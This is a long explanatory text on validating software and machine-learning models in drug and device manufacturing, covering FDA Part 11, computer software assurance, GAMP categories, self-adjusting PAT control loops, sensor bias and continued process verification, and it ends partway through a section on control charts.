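Part 11 of the FDA's regulations did more than any other rule to spread computer validation. It began in 1991, when the industry asked the FDA whether an electronic signature could replace the full handwritten one required on master production records. The FDA took six years to answer, and the resulting rule covers electronic records and signatures of every kind. It took effect in August 1997, as FDA's *Computerized Systems* notes, and applies alongside the older rules on what records must contain.

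Part 11 requires companies to validate systems that hold electronic records, restrict access to them, and keep audit trails. An audit trail is an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each record. Companies couldn't tell how far the rule extended, such as whether it covered a system whose records staff printed out and signed by hand. In the mid-1990s, before the rule came out, they were already unsure how much to validate. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, people once thought a company had to validate the computer's operating system and audit the firm that sold it. One consultant advised filing a change-control form before replacing a printer's toner cartridge.

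By 2003 the FDA had concluded that broad readings of Part 11 were raising costs far more than it had expected and discouraging new technology without benefiting public health. It kept the rule but applied it to fewer records. It also announced "enforcement discretion" over validation and audit trails, among other things, meaning it would pursue serious violations and let companies judge the rest by risk. ISPE notes that the FDA referred companies to GAMP, an industry guide, for advice on how much validation to do.

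Over-documentation was harder to get rid of, and the FDA returned to the problem with guidance on "computer software assurance". According to NSF's *FDA Final Guidance Computer Software Assurance (CSA)* (2026), the FDA published a draft in September 2022, a final version on 24 September 2025 and an update on 3 February 2026. The update came a day after new quality rules for medical devices took effect. The guidance covers software used to make medical devices, including AI tools. It does not apply to drug production, but the FDA's drug centre was consulted on it, and many drug companies also make devices.

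Under the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), a company identifies what each software function is for, then asks what would happen if it failed. The function poses a "high process risk" if a failure, however unlikely, could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. For example, the FDA considers the risk high when a program that automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line also checks them, but not when a qualified person checks them before use.

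For a high-risk function, the company might write each test step and the expected result in advance. For other functions, an experienced tester can try to break the software and note what happens. The FDA gives the example of a spreadsheet that graphs defects. A tester types words into a field meant for numbers, and an error appears. The company adds a rule that allows only numbers, tests again, and keeps a short record with the tester's name and the date. The FDA recommends using the software's own logs as evidence instead of printing screenshots.

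A company can also count the vendor's testing towards its own, and for some low-risk functions that may be all it needs. This is more relaxed than the Blue Book, though the company still has to assess the vendor. Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, reports that the agency did not address some of the industry's concerns about validating certain kinds of software and tools.

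### The GAMP categories

GAMP stands for Good Automated Manufacturing Practice. It began in 1991, when FDA inspectors found violations at British drug manufacturers and people from the industry formed a forum to work out what the agency expected. The forum's first two editions, in 1995 and 1996, were written for suppliers and set out who should test and document what. They already contained GAMP's main idea, that a proven commercial product with nothing for the user to change needs less validation than a program written for one customer.

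GAMP 4 added risk management in 2001. GAMP 5 followed in 2008 and its second edition in July 2022, according to *Review of GAMP®5 Second Edition*. ISPE publishes the guide, which has no legal force. Spectroscopy's *Understanding and Interpreting the New GAMP 5 Software Categories* points out that a company may depart from the guide if it thinks the matter through, manages the risk and documents this well.

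GAMP 4 had five categories of software. GAMP 5 dropped one of them, firmware, but kept the old numbers for the rest.

| Category | Example | Typical testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | An operating system or database engine | Record the version and check the installation. Tests of the application also exercise this software |
| 2. Firmware (dropped) | The program built into a laboratory balance | Test it as part of the instrument |
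| 3. Non-configured | Standard software for a temperature logger, used as sold | Test it against the company's requirements for its own use |
| 4. Configured | A laboratory records system in which the company sets up its own approval steps | Assess the supplier, then test the settings and the whole workflow |
| 5. Custom | Control software written for one factory's autoclave | Write specifications at every level, review the code, and test units, the whole program and real use |

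For category 1, an earlier article in Spectroscopy recommends recording the operating system's name, version and service packs, and explains that companies usually test the operating system implicitly when they test the application. Firmware lost its category because it had become too varied. The programs in a simple balance and a complex analyser are both firmware but need very different amounts of testing, so companies now place each piece of firmware in category 3, 4 or 5. Not everybody agreed with the change, and McDowall (2010) offered his own version with five categories in *Understanding and Interpreting the GAMP 5 Life Cycle Models for Software*.

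The scale is based on the idea that effort should rise with novelty and complexity. If thousands of companies run the same temperature logger, one of them has probably already found any serious fault, and the supplier has probably fixed it. Only one company runs the custom autoclave program, so it has to find the faults itself. Category 4 falls in between because many companies use the core product, but each chooses its own settings. Spectroscopy (2026) describes how a laboratory with configured spectrometer software can use the supplier's testing to reduce its own.

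The category is only a rough guide to how likely the software is to contain undiscovered faults, not to how much harm they could do. A custom program that prints the canteen menu belongs in category 5 but hardly needs testing, so companies also have to consider the risk to patients.

One product can also contain software of several kinds. In its software assurance guidance, the FDA gives the example of a commercial spreadsheet. The supplier's work and a correct installation may be enough if staff use it only to record times and temperatures, but the company may need to validate any formulas it adds to calculate whether a process is performing well.

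### Where a trained model fits

The company might run the model that checks images of filled vials with a free software library that thousands of others use, start from a network that someone else trained on ordinary photographs, and train it further on 50,000 images of its own vials. For such a system, TechnoLynx's *GAMP Software Categories Explained*, a page by a technology vendor, puts the library in category 1, the pre-trained network in category 3 or 4, and the training pipeline, the data and the resulting parameters in category 5.

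This seems right, but the usual reason for trusting the lower categories doesn't extend to the finished model. Other companies' experience with the library is evidence that it multiplies numbers correctly, but not that the model can distinguish a glass particle from an air bubble with this company's parameters. Almost all the novelty is in the parameters, so they belong in category 5. The standard advice for that category is to specify the program in detail and read the code, but the company can't do either for the parameters.

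TechnoLynx's *How to Classify and Validate AI/ML Software Under GAMP 5* lists three assumptions behind conventional validation: the same input gives the same output, the code fully defines the behaviour, and the evidence stays valid until someone changes the code. It claims that machine learning violates all three, but only the second really fails. The first normally holds for a frozen image model, which gives the same verdict on the same image. The third needs only a small change, since the company can treat new parameters like new code, though drift is a separate problem.

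The V model shows why. The company can write a user requirement, such as that the system must reject at least 99 percent of vials containing a glass particle above a certain size and wrongly reject no more than two percent of good vials. It can also specify what the rest of the system does when an image is blurred or the camera fails. But it can't write the design specification for recognising glass. If someone could "define" that problem in the FDA's 1976 sense, the company could have written an ordinary program. It can specify the training data, the type of network and the training procedure, but these describe how the company made the model, not how the model distinguishes glass from a bubble.

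So the traceability table links the requirement directly to a test of the finished model. Three well-chosen inputs are no longer enough, because no programmer can read the model and confirm that it treats all other images the same way. The company has to rely on statistics, as in the earlier calculation for clean runs. To show a miss rate below one in 100 at the same 95 percent confidence, it needs to test 299 bad vials if the model misses none of them, 473 if it misses one and 773 if it misses three.

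The table is also less useful for dealing with changes. Retraining the vial model to recognise a new kind of particle might make it worse at finding an old one, and the table would not show this. A company that tests only the intended change could miss the problem, just as the proofreaders in the Blue Book missed the "150 ml".

### How GAMP's authors adapted the method

*Applying GAMP® Concepts to Machine Learning* (Staib, Williams and Wyn, 2023) treats the model as one subsystem in a larger computer system. Conventional validation still works for most of that system, including its user accounts, security, reports and, in the vial example, the mechanism that removes rejected vials from the line. For the model itself, developers choose performance measures early and use them as requirements. They then train, evaluate and adjust the model repeatedly until it meets them.

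The data take over much of the specifications' role. The developers fit the model to training data and compare versions of it on what data scientists call validation data. They keep a separate set of test data out of this work and use it only to judge the final model. The term "validation data" can cause confusion because in the drug industry "validation" means proof that a system is fit for use. A model's results on its validation data are not such proof, because the developers used those data to choose the model.

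Staib and colleagues illustrate this with software that highlights early tooth decay in dental X-rays. The developers built a prototype with 130 X-rays from one practice, and five specialist radiologists marked the decay in each. The prototype performed poorly on X-rays from other places, so the developers collected images from ten practices and set aside 20 percent, chosen at random within each practice, as test data. In a later clinical study, dentists found 75.8 percent of early decay with the software and 44.3 percent without it. Staib and colleagues give no figure for false alarms, although one aim was to avoid an unacceptable increase in them.

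The test data were separate from the training data but came from the same ten practices. They could show how well the model worked on new patients at those practices, but they were much weaker evidence of how it would work at an eleventh practice with a different X-ray machine. The prototype had failed at just such an unfamiliar practice. A stricter test would have kept all the images from two or three practices out of the training data. A drug company could do the same with all the vials from one supplier or production line.

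The developers also left the training code out of their processes for maintaining the product and checking its performance, because they did not consider training part of the product. That is defensible if the company tests each new version thoroughly before release. It would be inadequate for approving the retraining procedure itself, because that procedure would then need to be validated.

When a model does badly on some kind of input, Staib and colleagues recommend retraining it under change control. Suppose the vial model does badly on a new supplier's glass. The company collects images of the new vials and adds some to the training data and the rest to the test set. It then tests both the old model and the retrained one on the enlarged test set. The old model's score will probably fall because the test is now harder. If the company instead compared the retrained model's score on the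 enlarged set with the old model's score on the original set, it might reject a real improvement.

According to *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition* (Wyn and Clark, 2023), the second edition of GAMP 5 keeps the principles and framework of the first but puts more weight on "critical thinking" by experienced specialists. It also adds an appendix on machine learning, D11. ISPE (2025) then published a separate 290-page GAMP guide to AI, which applies to standard, configurable and custom systems. A company therefore has to look at the model's data and performance whichever category it chooses.

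Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, who led the project, write in *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (2025) that companies had been asking them whether they could validate AI, and how. Their answer includes checking that data are fit for purpose, keeping records that connect each decision to a model version, and monitoring with live data after release.

### Models that learn in use

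The 2022 edition also introduced the term "dynamic systems", for systems that update their own models. *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* (Müller, Keine and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds, which retrain their models after a set time, after a set number of new data points, when a performance measure crosses a threshold, or with every data point. In all four, the new version goes into use automatically. If people test and approve each version first, the system counts as static, however often the model is updated. So a system that replaced its model every three months would be dynamic if nobody checked the new version, even though the model's parameters stayed fixed between updates.

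The AI guide does not rule such systems out, unlike the draft European rules (discussed in a later section), which would keep them out of critical uses. In an interview for Bioprocess Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, two of the guide's leaders said that dynamic systems need thorough control of model changes and criteria for stopping. Müller and colleagues summarise the guide as calling for sound data management, tests specific to the learning, human oversight, and clear triggers that halt the learning when something goes wrong. While staff look for the cause, the system can fall back on a stable model that does not learn.

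They also recommend reviewing changes across many versions. Suppose a model updates every week and the automatic check compares each version only with the previous one. A loss of 0.1 percentage points in the detection rate for bad vials is too small for the check to catch, but after 50 such updates the rate has fallen by five percentage points. Comparing every version with the original, on a fixed set of vials, would reveal the decline. Chance errors also accumulate. If there is a 1 in 20 chance each week that the check passes a worse version, the chance of at least one bad update in a year is 93 percent.

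If a model changes with every data point, the company may be unable to reconstruct exactly which parameters were in use when a doubtful vial was evaluated. Müller and colleagues advise saving interim versions, which would let investigators recover a model close to the one used for the decision, though perhaps not the exact one.

Müller and colleagues also describe a real dynamic system on a line that makes plastic syringes around the clock. Moulds wear out and the properties of the plastic vary from batch to batch, so the best machine settings keep changing. The software learns from hundreds of sensor signals and recommends new settings, which must stay within ranges the company has already validated.

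The company introduced the software in stages. At first it ran alongside the normal process, and experts could see its recommendations but did not have to follow them. Next, a qualified person accepted or declined each recommendation. In the third stage, the model updates automatically, but a new version goes live only if the process is within specification and the version scores better than the last. A fully closed retraining loop is still to come. Müller and colleagues report that output rose by five percent and varied 30 percent less between shifts, with fewer short stops. They do not explain how they separated the software's effect from that of other changes on the line.

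They conclude that the software has no direct impact on product quality, because the existing inspection of every syringe stays in place. The FDA's software assurance guidance lists software that adjusts process settings without human review as generally high-risk, but it also lets companies consider later inspection when deciding how much testing to do.

The safety of the syringes therefore depends on the validated ranges and the final inspection, and much less on what the model has learned. This is a good way to use a learning model whose behaviour nobody can specify, provided that the inspection can detect any fault the new settings might cause. It would not work for the model that inspects vials, because that model is the final check. If it learns to overlook a glass particle, there may be nothing after it to stop the vial from reaching a patient.

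## Self-adjusting processes and how regulators validated them

The software on the syringe line changes the machine's settings because moulds wear out and plastic varies. Drug regulators had accepted processes with variable settings long before anyone proposed letting software learn them. In process analytical technology (PAT), a company measures quality attributes during production and uses the readings to adjust the process. The settings may differ from batch to batch, but the rule that determines them stays the same, and the company validates that rule. Validation becomes much harder if the rule also changes.

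### Blending until the powder is mixed

Many tablets begin as powders in a rotating blender. Traditionally, a company chose a blending time, used it to make its qualification batches and kept it for every later batch. FDA's *PAT* (2004), a guidance document for manufacturers, objected to this practice. Many procedures were "treated as being frozen", and companies had to handle many changes through regulatory submissions. The FDA thought this perception of rigid regulation was one reason the industry hesitated to adopt new methods, and it considered the hesitancy bad for public health. It had begun a wider programme to modernise its manufacturing rules in August 2002.

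The FDA's example of a frozen procedure was "blend for 10 minutes". Official standards for raw materials generally cover only chemical identity and purity, so two deliveries of the same powder can both pass even if one is much coarser. Ten minutes may be enough to mix one delivery but not the other. A fixed blending time then passes the variation in the raw material on to the tablets.

Under PAT, the step ends with "the achievement of the desired material attribute", which here means an even mixture. The company still tracks how long blending takes. If batches usually take 8 to 12 minutes and one is still uneven after 20, something may be wrong with the powder, the blender or the sensor. The FDA therefore asked companies to set a range of acceptable times and decide in advance what to do about a batch outside it.

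The FDA expected companies to understand a process before letting it adjust itself. This meant identifying and explaining all critical sources of variability, ensuring the process could manage them, and being able to predict product quality accurately across the permitted materials and conditions. A record of good batches might not be enough. If the risk was high, a correlation between a sensor reading and product quality might need a physical explanation. This standard is demanding for machine learning because a model can predict well even when no one can explain why.

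### From the sensor to the release decision

One common sensor uses near-infrared light, which different substances absorb at different wavelengths. The company can build a sapphire window into a blender's wall and bolt the analyser outside it. Because the blender rotates, a trigger starts each reading only when powder covers the window. Each reading produces a spectrum, a curve showing how much light the powder absorbed or reflected at each wavelength.

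A statistical model converts this curve into a quantity such as the drug content. To build the model, the company collects spectra from samples that its laboratory has also analysed by a conventional method. It then fits a formula that predicts the laboratory results from the spectra, often using partial least squares, a form of regression suited to measurements that rise and fall together. FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) recommends using material from several suppliers or lots and a range of concentrations wider than the specification allows. A model fitted only to mixtures within the specification may fail to detect one outside it. The company must then test the model on independent samples.

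For blending, the model can instead track how fast the spectrum is changing, and the controller stops the blender when that rate falls below a threshold. The spectrum may settle only briefly, so the FDA suggests requiring the rate to stay below the threshold for a set number of revolutions. If the tablet contains very little drug, the spectrum may settle once the main ingredients are mixed, while the drug is still in clumps. Powder stuck to the window can also distort the readings. Each reading should cover about as much powder as goes into one tablet, because a larger sample could average out differences between tablets.

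Stopping the blender is the simplest kind of adjustment. On a continuous production line, a controller can keep correcting the settings. In feedback control, it measures the output and corrects any error, for example by slowing the drug feeder when the powder contains too much drug. In feed-forward control, it measures the incoming material and changes a later step before an error occurs, for example by adjusting the force of the tablet press to suit the powder. Feed-forward control acts sooner, but it relies on predicting correctly how the material will behave. Only a measurement further down the line can show that a prediction was wrong, so engineers often combine the two methods.

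The company can also use these measurements to decide whether to release the batch. The FDA calls this real-time release and regards it as an extension of parametric release, which US companies have used since 1985 for products sterilised by heat in their final containers. They release such products based on data from the sterilisation cycle instead of waiting for a sterility test. Real-time release adds measurements of the material itself. A company needs the FDA's agreement before it starts using real-time release for a product the agency has approved for sale.

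Some of the properties used to release a batch are predicted rather than measured directly. One example is how quickly tablets dissolve, which is normally measured in a standard laboratory test. In slides about its own real-time release method, the US drug company Vertex (2016) described using a statistical model to predict a dissolution rate and putting that rate into a modified Noyes-Whitney equation, a physical law of how solids dissolve. The physical law limits what the statistical model has to learn, which makes the prediction easier to check than one from a purely statistical model.

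PAT also lets manufacturers examine far more of a batch than a laboratory could. That helps with the sampling problem that made the tests on intravenous fluids ineffective, but a thousand readings from one sensor can all share the same error.

### Validating the rule behind the settings

A company can't validate a self-adjusting process by showing that one group of settings works, because the next batch may need different ones. In its 2011 guidance on process validation, the FDA advised companies to "focus on the measurement system and control loop for the measured attribute" during process design and qualification. The goal of validation remained the same as for any other process.

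Suppose that three qualification batches take 8, 11 and 9 minutes to blend. All three would have departed from the protocol under the old instruction, but under PAT they are acceptable if each was properly mixed when the blender stopped. The company checks this by testing samples with a conventional method. Under the FDA's near-infrared guidance, the company should also stop the blender as soon as the sensor signals the end point, because further blending might finish the mixing and conceal that the signal had come too early.

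Engineers can test a continuous line by disturbing it on purpose. They might slow a feeder by five percent or switch to a coarser powder, then measure how quickly the controller returns the drug content to its target and how much bad material the line makes in the meantime. They also need to test what happens when the sensor fails. The FDA recommends a contingency plan for sensor failure, because without one the company might have to reject material it can no longer measure.

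The controller is often a short program that a second programmer can read, so the V model works for it. The sensor's statistical model needs more of the evidence required for a trained AI model. To validate the loop, the company has to use both methods and also show that the parts work together.

Under FDA's draft *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), a controller's minor adjustments, such as moving a valve, typically need no additional approval from the quality unit if they stay within limits that the company set beforehand and justified scientifically. The quality unit must have approved those limits, and it must review the production data before it accepts or rejects each batch.

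### How a biased sensor misleads a controller

A controller can only correct the errors its sensor detects. Let e be the true error in a powder's drug content, in percentage points above or below the target of 100 percent. Let b be the sensor's bias, so that the sensor shows an error of e + b. After each reading the controller corrects a fraction k of the error shown:

e_next = e − k(e + b)

Suppose the powder starts on target, the sensor reads three points too high, and k is 0.5. The controller responds to the false reading by reducing the amount of drug.

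| Corrections made | True error | Error shown by the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −2.25 | +0.75 |
| 3 | −2.625 | +0.375 |
| Many | −3 | 0 |

The sensor eventually shows the product on target, but the powder contains three percent too little drug. The value of k affects how fast this happens, but the final error is always −b. Without the controller, the powder would have stayed on target despite the faulty sensor, and the display would have kept showing +3, which might have led somebody to check the sensor.

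If the company also uses the same sensor to release batches, no later step will reveal the mistake. Real-time release is therefore safest when it includes a measurement with different weaknesses, such as an occasional laboratory test or a check of how much drug the feeders have used. In the example, that check would show the feeder delivering about three percent less drug than usual for the same amount of powder.

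A comparison with the laboratory can find such a bias with few samples. If the two methods typically differ by 1.5 points on a single sample because of random error, the average difference over nine samples has a standard error of 0.5 points, so a bias of three points would be obvious. A test that recorded only passes and fails would need far more samples.

Manufacturers make comparisons of this kind. *In‐line Raman spectroscopy real‐time glucose prediction method* describes a sensor that uses laser light to estimate how much glucose the bacteria have left in fermentation tanks used to make a pneumococcal vaccine. Software checks whether the spectrum behind each prediction is unusual. Staff also compare the sensor with a laboratory analyser after replacing the probe, because they consider that a risky moment. In three commercial-scale batches, with seven manual samples from each, the sensor's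 predictions typically differed from the sample measurements by 0.94 grams per litre.

That figure combines steady bias with random scatter, and a controller responds to them differently. With k at 0.5, independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point make the product vary by only about 0.58 points, because successive errors partly cancel, but a steady bias of one point shifts the product by the full point. A company should therefore look at the average difference, keeping its sign, as well as the typical size of the error.

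The controller also has to be stable. Each correction multiplies the displayed error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2. If the controller acts on the previous reading because the newest one isn't ready, k must stay below 1. A value of 1.5 works with immediate readings, but with this delay each correction comes too late and the swings in the error grow. Delay matters just as much for AI systems that learn from feedback, since the feedback may take weeks to arrive.

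### Keeping the sensor's model up to date

The statistical model behind a sensor can become less accurate over time even if nobody changes it. For example, a new supplier's filler might have finer grains, which scatter light differently. If this shifts the model's estimate of the drug content, the controller will correct for an error that doesn't exist and move the tablets' actual drug content away from the target. An ageing lamp or a different analyser can have similar effects. The FDA notes that regular checks are particularly important for near-infrared methods, because these methods are very sensitive to the process and few reference standards are available in real time.

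When the checks show a problem, the company recalibrates the model under change control. It adds samples that represent the new conditions, refits the model and tests it on independent samples. How much the company must tell the regulator depends on the change. Under the FDA's scheme, adding a few spectra without altering the model's main features may need only the approval of the site's quality unit. Replacing an analyser used for real-time release can require the FDA's prior approval if the change calls for a new calibration model.

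The European Medicines Agency makes a similar distinction. In its fictitious example of a near-infrared test for tablets, the company can add new samples to the calibration under its normal GMP controls, provided they fit the approved scope of the method (EMA, 2024). It must apply for a variation, a formal change to the approval, if it changes the type of algorithm or increases the number of latent variables (the combinations of wavelengths the model uses to make its prediction) from four to five.

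Adding samples is a small change in that example because the model has only four latent variables, and the company can easily compare the new formula with the old one. The distinction is less useful for a large neural network. Training it further on a few hundred new images leaves the algorithm and the number of parameters the same but can change its outputs on old images. A regulator who adopted this distinction for neural networks would need to judge an update by its effect on performance, even if the company had added little data.

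### Rating a model by its effect on quality

Companies can't test every model equally thoroughly. ICH, the international body that coordinates drug regulation, has guidelines on drug development (Q8), risk management (Q9) and quality systems (Q10). The accompanying guide, *Points to Consider (R2)* (2011), covers mathematical models among other subjects. The version published by the FDA sorts models by how much product quality depends on them.

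| Impact | Role of the model | Example | Evidence for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Supports development | A model used to improve a tablet recipe | How the company used it to make decisions |
| Medium | Helps to assure quality alongside other evidence | A feed-forward model that adjusts the tablet press | Assumptions, inputs and outputs, and a comparison of predictions with measurements |
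| High | Its prediction is a significant indicator of quality | A model that replaces a laboratory test of dissolution | Detailed data, tests on independent samples, and plans for checking it in use |

The same model can fall into different classes depending on how it is used. Its impact is probably medium if a company uses it to monitor production but still tests the finished tablets in the laboratory, and high if its output replaces the laboratory test. An AI model needs both GAMP and ICH assessments because GAMP categories mainly reflect how likely software is to contain undiscovered faults, whereas the ICH classes reflect how much damage a wrong prediction could do. The model that inspects filled vials would be high-impact, while the software that adjusts the syringe machine could reasonably fall into a lower class because of the separate inspection.

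For high-impact models, ICH suggests comparing predictions with conventional test results when the company first uses the model, and again throughout its life. The company should also decide in advance which changes in materials or equipment will trigger an update, and what staff should do when the model predicts a result outside the specification. Low-impact models typically need no such checks.

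### A continuous tablet line

Vertex makes Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis drug with three active ingredients, on a continuous line. Spectroscopy's *Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Model Lifecycle Management* (2023), by Larry McDermott of Vertex, describes how the company checks that the powder contains the right amount of each ingredient before it reaches the tablet press. Feeders that weigh themselves as they dispense provide one estimate, with an acceptable range of 90 to 110 percent of the target. A near-infrared sensor and nine statistical models provide another, classifying each ingredient as typical, too low or too high, with limits of 95 and 105 percent.

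A result outside the narrower range serves as a warning. If the feeder data show that the powder is outside its specification, the line separates it from the rest. In McDermott's account, the near-infrared models are used to warn and classify, and he does not describe a controller that uses their results to adjust the feeders. This use of PAT is cautious because a bias in the models could cause false or missed warnings but would not directly pull the drug content off target, as it does in the worked example. The two estimates also depend on different instruments, so a disagreement between them can reveal a fault in either.

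Vertex tested each model on laboratory-analysed samples that it had not used to build the model, then on hundreds more samples covering a wider range, and finally on all earlier production data, which included tens of thousands of spectra. During production, software calculates how badly each new spectrum fits the model and how far the sample lies from the centre of the calibration data. If either figure is too high, the system withholds the result and sounds an alarm. Developers of AI systems could similarly withhold a model's output when an input is unlike its training data, although the output can still be wrong when the input looks familiar.

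The company also compares the results with other tests every year. During trial runs, one model flagged powder that laboratory analysis showed was within specification, because the calibration samples had not varied enough. Vertex added samples, changed the wavelength range and validated the new version, which took five weeks. It made another update when a contract manufacturer began to use the method on equipment that the calibration data had not covered. McDermott estimates that a typical update can take up to two months.

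Vertex developed three sets of models in 2018 and began using them in production in mid-2019. By 2023 it had updated two of the sets, and the third was still performing well in its original form. Frequent retraining is therefore not always necessary if the first calibration covers enough variation.

### Why few companies adopted it

The available figures suggest slow adoption. *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA officials counted at least 15 approved applications that used such models between 2012 and 2025, from only eight companies. Eleven involved continuous manufacturing. One of the batch processes used a model to control feeding when making a biosimilar antibody, a near-copy of an existing biological drug. Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, described 15 applications over thirteen years as progress, but "still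 an outlier".

Another indicator is the number of drugs made on continuous lines, where PAT is particularly useful because staff can't easily stop the process to take samples. The first approval came in July 2015 for Orkambi, also from Vertex. *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that there were 17 by May 2026. Neither number counts every use of PAT. A company may use a near-infrared sensor to identify raw materials or monitor a dryer without having a continuous line, and the FDA wrote in 2021 that use of such sensors was increasing. Companies seem to have been more willing to install new sensors than to let models control the process.

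In 2004 the FDA thought fear of the regulator was part of the explanation. New sensors could also reveal variation that a company had never noticed in an approved process. To reassure companies, the FDA said it did not intend to inspect research data collected on existing products to try out a new sensor, except in exceptional cases. It also trained a special team to review and inspect PAT systems, and allowed companies to submit a comparability protocol, which sets out planned changes for approval in advance.

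Slow reviews don't seem to be the main obstacle now. Of the 15 applications in the FDA review, 12 were approved early, an average of about 20 days before their target dates, and the other three had problems unrelated to the models. But the review included only successful applications, so it doesn't measure how many other companies gave up, or never started because they expected trouble.

Maintaining the models is probably a more lasting problem. A Vertex employee told Automation World that "the model always needs maintenance", and described having to file a new model and wait for another approval before using it. But McDermott writes that Vertex only had to notify regulators after making its updates for Trikafta. The two accounts may concern different kinds of change, since the FDA treats a few added spectra very differently from a new method. Even without a regulatory delay, five weeks of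 work by specialists is a lot for a company that makes dozens of cheap products with materials from many suppliers.

An industry expert quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said that few contractors could take over continuous production if a company's own line failed, so the company's only backup would be to return to batches. He also complained that the FDA's testing requirements suited batch production better. A company may therefore have good business reasons to keep a frozen process, even if a self-adjusting one would make more consistent tablets.

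### Which learning systems could pass the same test

A PAT controller responds to new readings, but they do not change the rule it follows. Given the same readings and recent history, it makes the same adjustment in December as in January. Engineers can therefore test the rule before use and rely on those tests until someone changes the rule or the process. They cannot rely on tests of an adaptive model in the same way once its parameters change.

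Some forms of learning can still be validated. Suppose software can adjust k in the earlier equation, but only between 0.2 and 0.8. Each correction then reduces the displayed error to at most 80 percent of its previous size, whichever values the software chooses and however often it changes them. An error of three points will fall below 0.1 within 16 corrections. The company has therefore validated every rule the software could learn, including untested ones.

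The proof depends on the process responding as expected. If a new powder made each adjustment three times as strong, a k of 0.8 would act like 2.4, and the error would grow. The company would need to determine the range of possible responses by experiment and set limits on k with a margin of safety. Those limits would not correct for a biased sensor. A process with several linked settings is harder to analyze, because switching between rules that are each stable can make the whole system unstable.

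Software could also learn to correct the sensor. Each day, the laboratory might measure several samples, and the software would adjust the sensor's reading by up to half a point towards the laboratory's result. If the total correction reached two points, the software would stop adjusting and call an engineer. Only one number changes, a separate test provides the correct answer, and one day of wrong laboratory results can do only limited harm. The software could not learn from the sensor's own readings, because in the worked example those readings end up showing no error.

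A well-controlled process can also produce poor training data. If the controller keeps the drug content close to 100 percent, the new data will contain almost no examples of 90 or 110 percent. A model that gradually replaces its old calibration data with recent production data could get worse at detecting the faults the company installed it to detect. The company would need to keep the original samples of bad mixtures in the training data and test every new version on a separate set.

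European regulators have considered frequent updates for such models. EMA's *Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models* (2024) covers machine learning, though it doesn't focus on AI. For medium- and high-risk models, a company would submit a maintenance protocol that explains how it will monitor performance, what will trigger an update and which results the updated model must achieve. EMA's examples include updating a model every ten operating hours. High-risk models would also need a validity domain, the range of conditions in which the company has shown that the model performs well enough.

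The control-loop method suits a learning system if limiting its parameters or actions also limits the harm it can do, a quick and reliable measurement shows when it is wrong, and the company knows what result it wants. Real systems meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Learning system | Limits on what it can do | Independent measurement | Is control-loop validation suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
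| Corrects a sensor by one number | A maximum daily and total correction | Daily laboratory tests | Yes |
| Adjusts a syringe machine | Settings stay within validated ranges | Inspection of every syringe | Yes, for faults the inspection can detect |
| Updates a vial inspection model after each shift | Limits on parameters don't give a known limit on errors | Test vials of known condition, but rare errors need hundreds | Only if the company tests each version before use |
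| An assistant that uses notes from past cases | The wording of a note can affect answers unpredictably | Expert review, often late and sometimes disputed | No |

The vial model fails mainly because of its measurements. Suppose inspectors review only the vials the model rejects and correct it when a rejected vial is clean. Every correction teaches the model to reject less, but the inspectors never see vials in which the model missed a glass particle. The feedback is biased in the same way as the sensor, so learning from it makes the model worse even though its figures improve as wrongful rejections fall.

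The company could send vials with known glass particles through the line and count how many the model misses. Testing 299 vials without a miss would support a miss rate below one in 100, but only for the version tested. The company would therefore have to repeat the test after each shift and hold back the new version until it had the result. It could reuse the same vials only if it never trained the model on them or used the test results to choose between versions.

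## Monitoring a process after approval

A model that updates itself needs repeated testing, but even a process that nobody alters on purpose can change as suppliers switch raw materials, filters wear out and experienced operators leave. Drug companies used to repeat their validation runs from time to time to check for such changes. Regulators now expect them to keep analysing production data for as long as they make the product, a practice the FDA calls continued process verification. The same statistical methods work for AI models, but only if somebody can find out whether the model's outputs were correct and has a stable baseline for comparison.

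### The lifecycle of 2011

In its 2011 guidance, the FDA redefined process validation as collecting and evaluating data from the design of a process through commercial production. It divided the work into three stages. During process design, the company works out how to make the product and which variables matter, mostly through laboratory and small-scale experiments. During process qualification, it qualifies the equipment and makes full-size batches. The FDA no longer automatically accepted three batches as enough. The third stage, continued process verification, lasts until the company stops making the product.

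The FDA also said that a manufacturer has to understand where variation comes from, detect and measure it, understand its effect on the product, and control it in proportion to the risk. A tablet maker might learn from experiments that damp powder makes weak tablets. It would then measure the moisture in every delivery and dry the powder when necessary. If the powder's shade also varies but has no effect on the tablets, the company does not need to control it.

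The FDA warned that previously undetected sources of variation would probably affect even a well-designed process. It therefore advised companies to keep sampling as heavily as they did during qualification until they could estimate the normal variability, and then to cut back. It also advised them to use complaints, reports of side effects and the observations of production staff. It recommended that a statistician, or someone with similar training, design the monitoring, and that the procedures guard against both overreacting to single events and missing a real change.

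The European counterpart is called ongoing process verification. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015) applies it to every product, however the company first validated the process, and tells companies to consider "incremental changes over time". A new validation guide from PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between drug inspectorates, took effect on 1 October 2026. *PIC/S updates guideline on process qualification and validation studies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the new guide replaces one from 2007. Under the new guide, ongoing verification "has taken the place of periodic revalidation". That largely meets Witcher's objection to periodic retests, because a company with a result for every batch can look back and see when a problem began.

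### Control charts and Cpk

The usual tool is a control chart. The company plots one result per batch, in order, and draws limits on either side of the average:

control limits = mean ± 3σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results scatter. The limits come from the process's past results, not from the specification. If the results follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, only about one in 370 will fall outside the limits. A result outside the limits is therefore a reason to look for a cause, even if the batch meets its specification and the company can sell it.

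A second figure, the capability index Cpk, compares the scatter with the specification. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* defines it with USL and LSL as the upper and lower specification limits:

Cpk = min((USL − mean)/3σ, (mean − LSL)/3σ)

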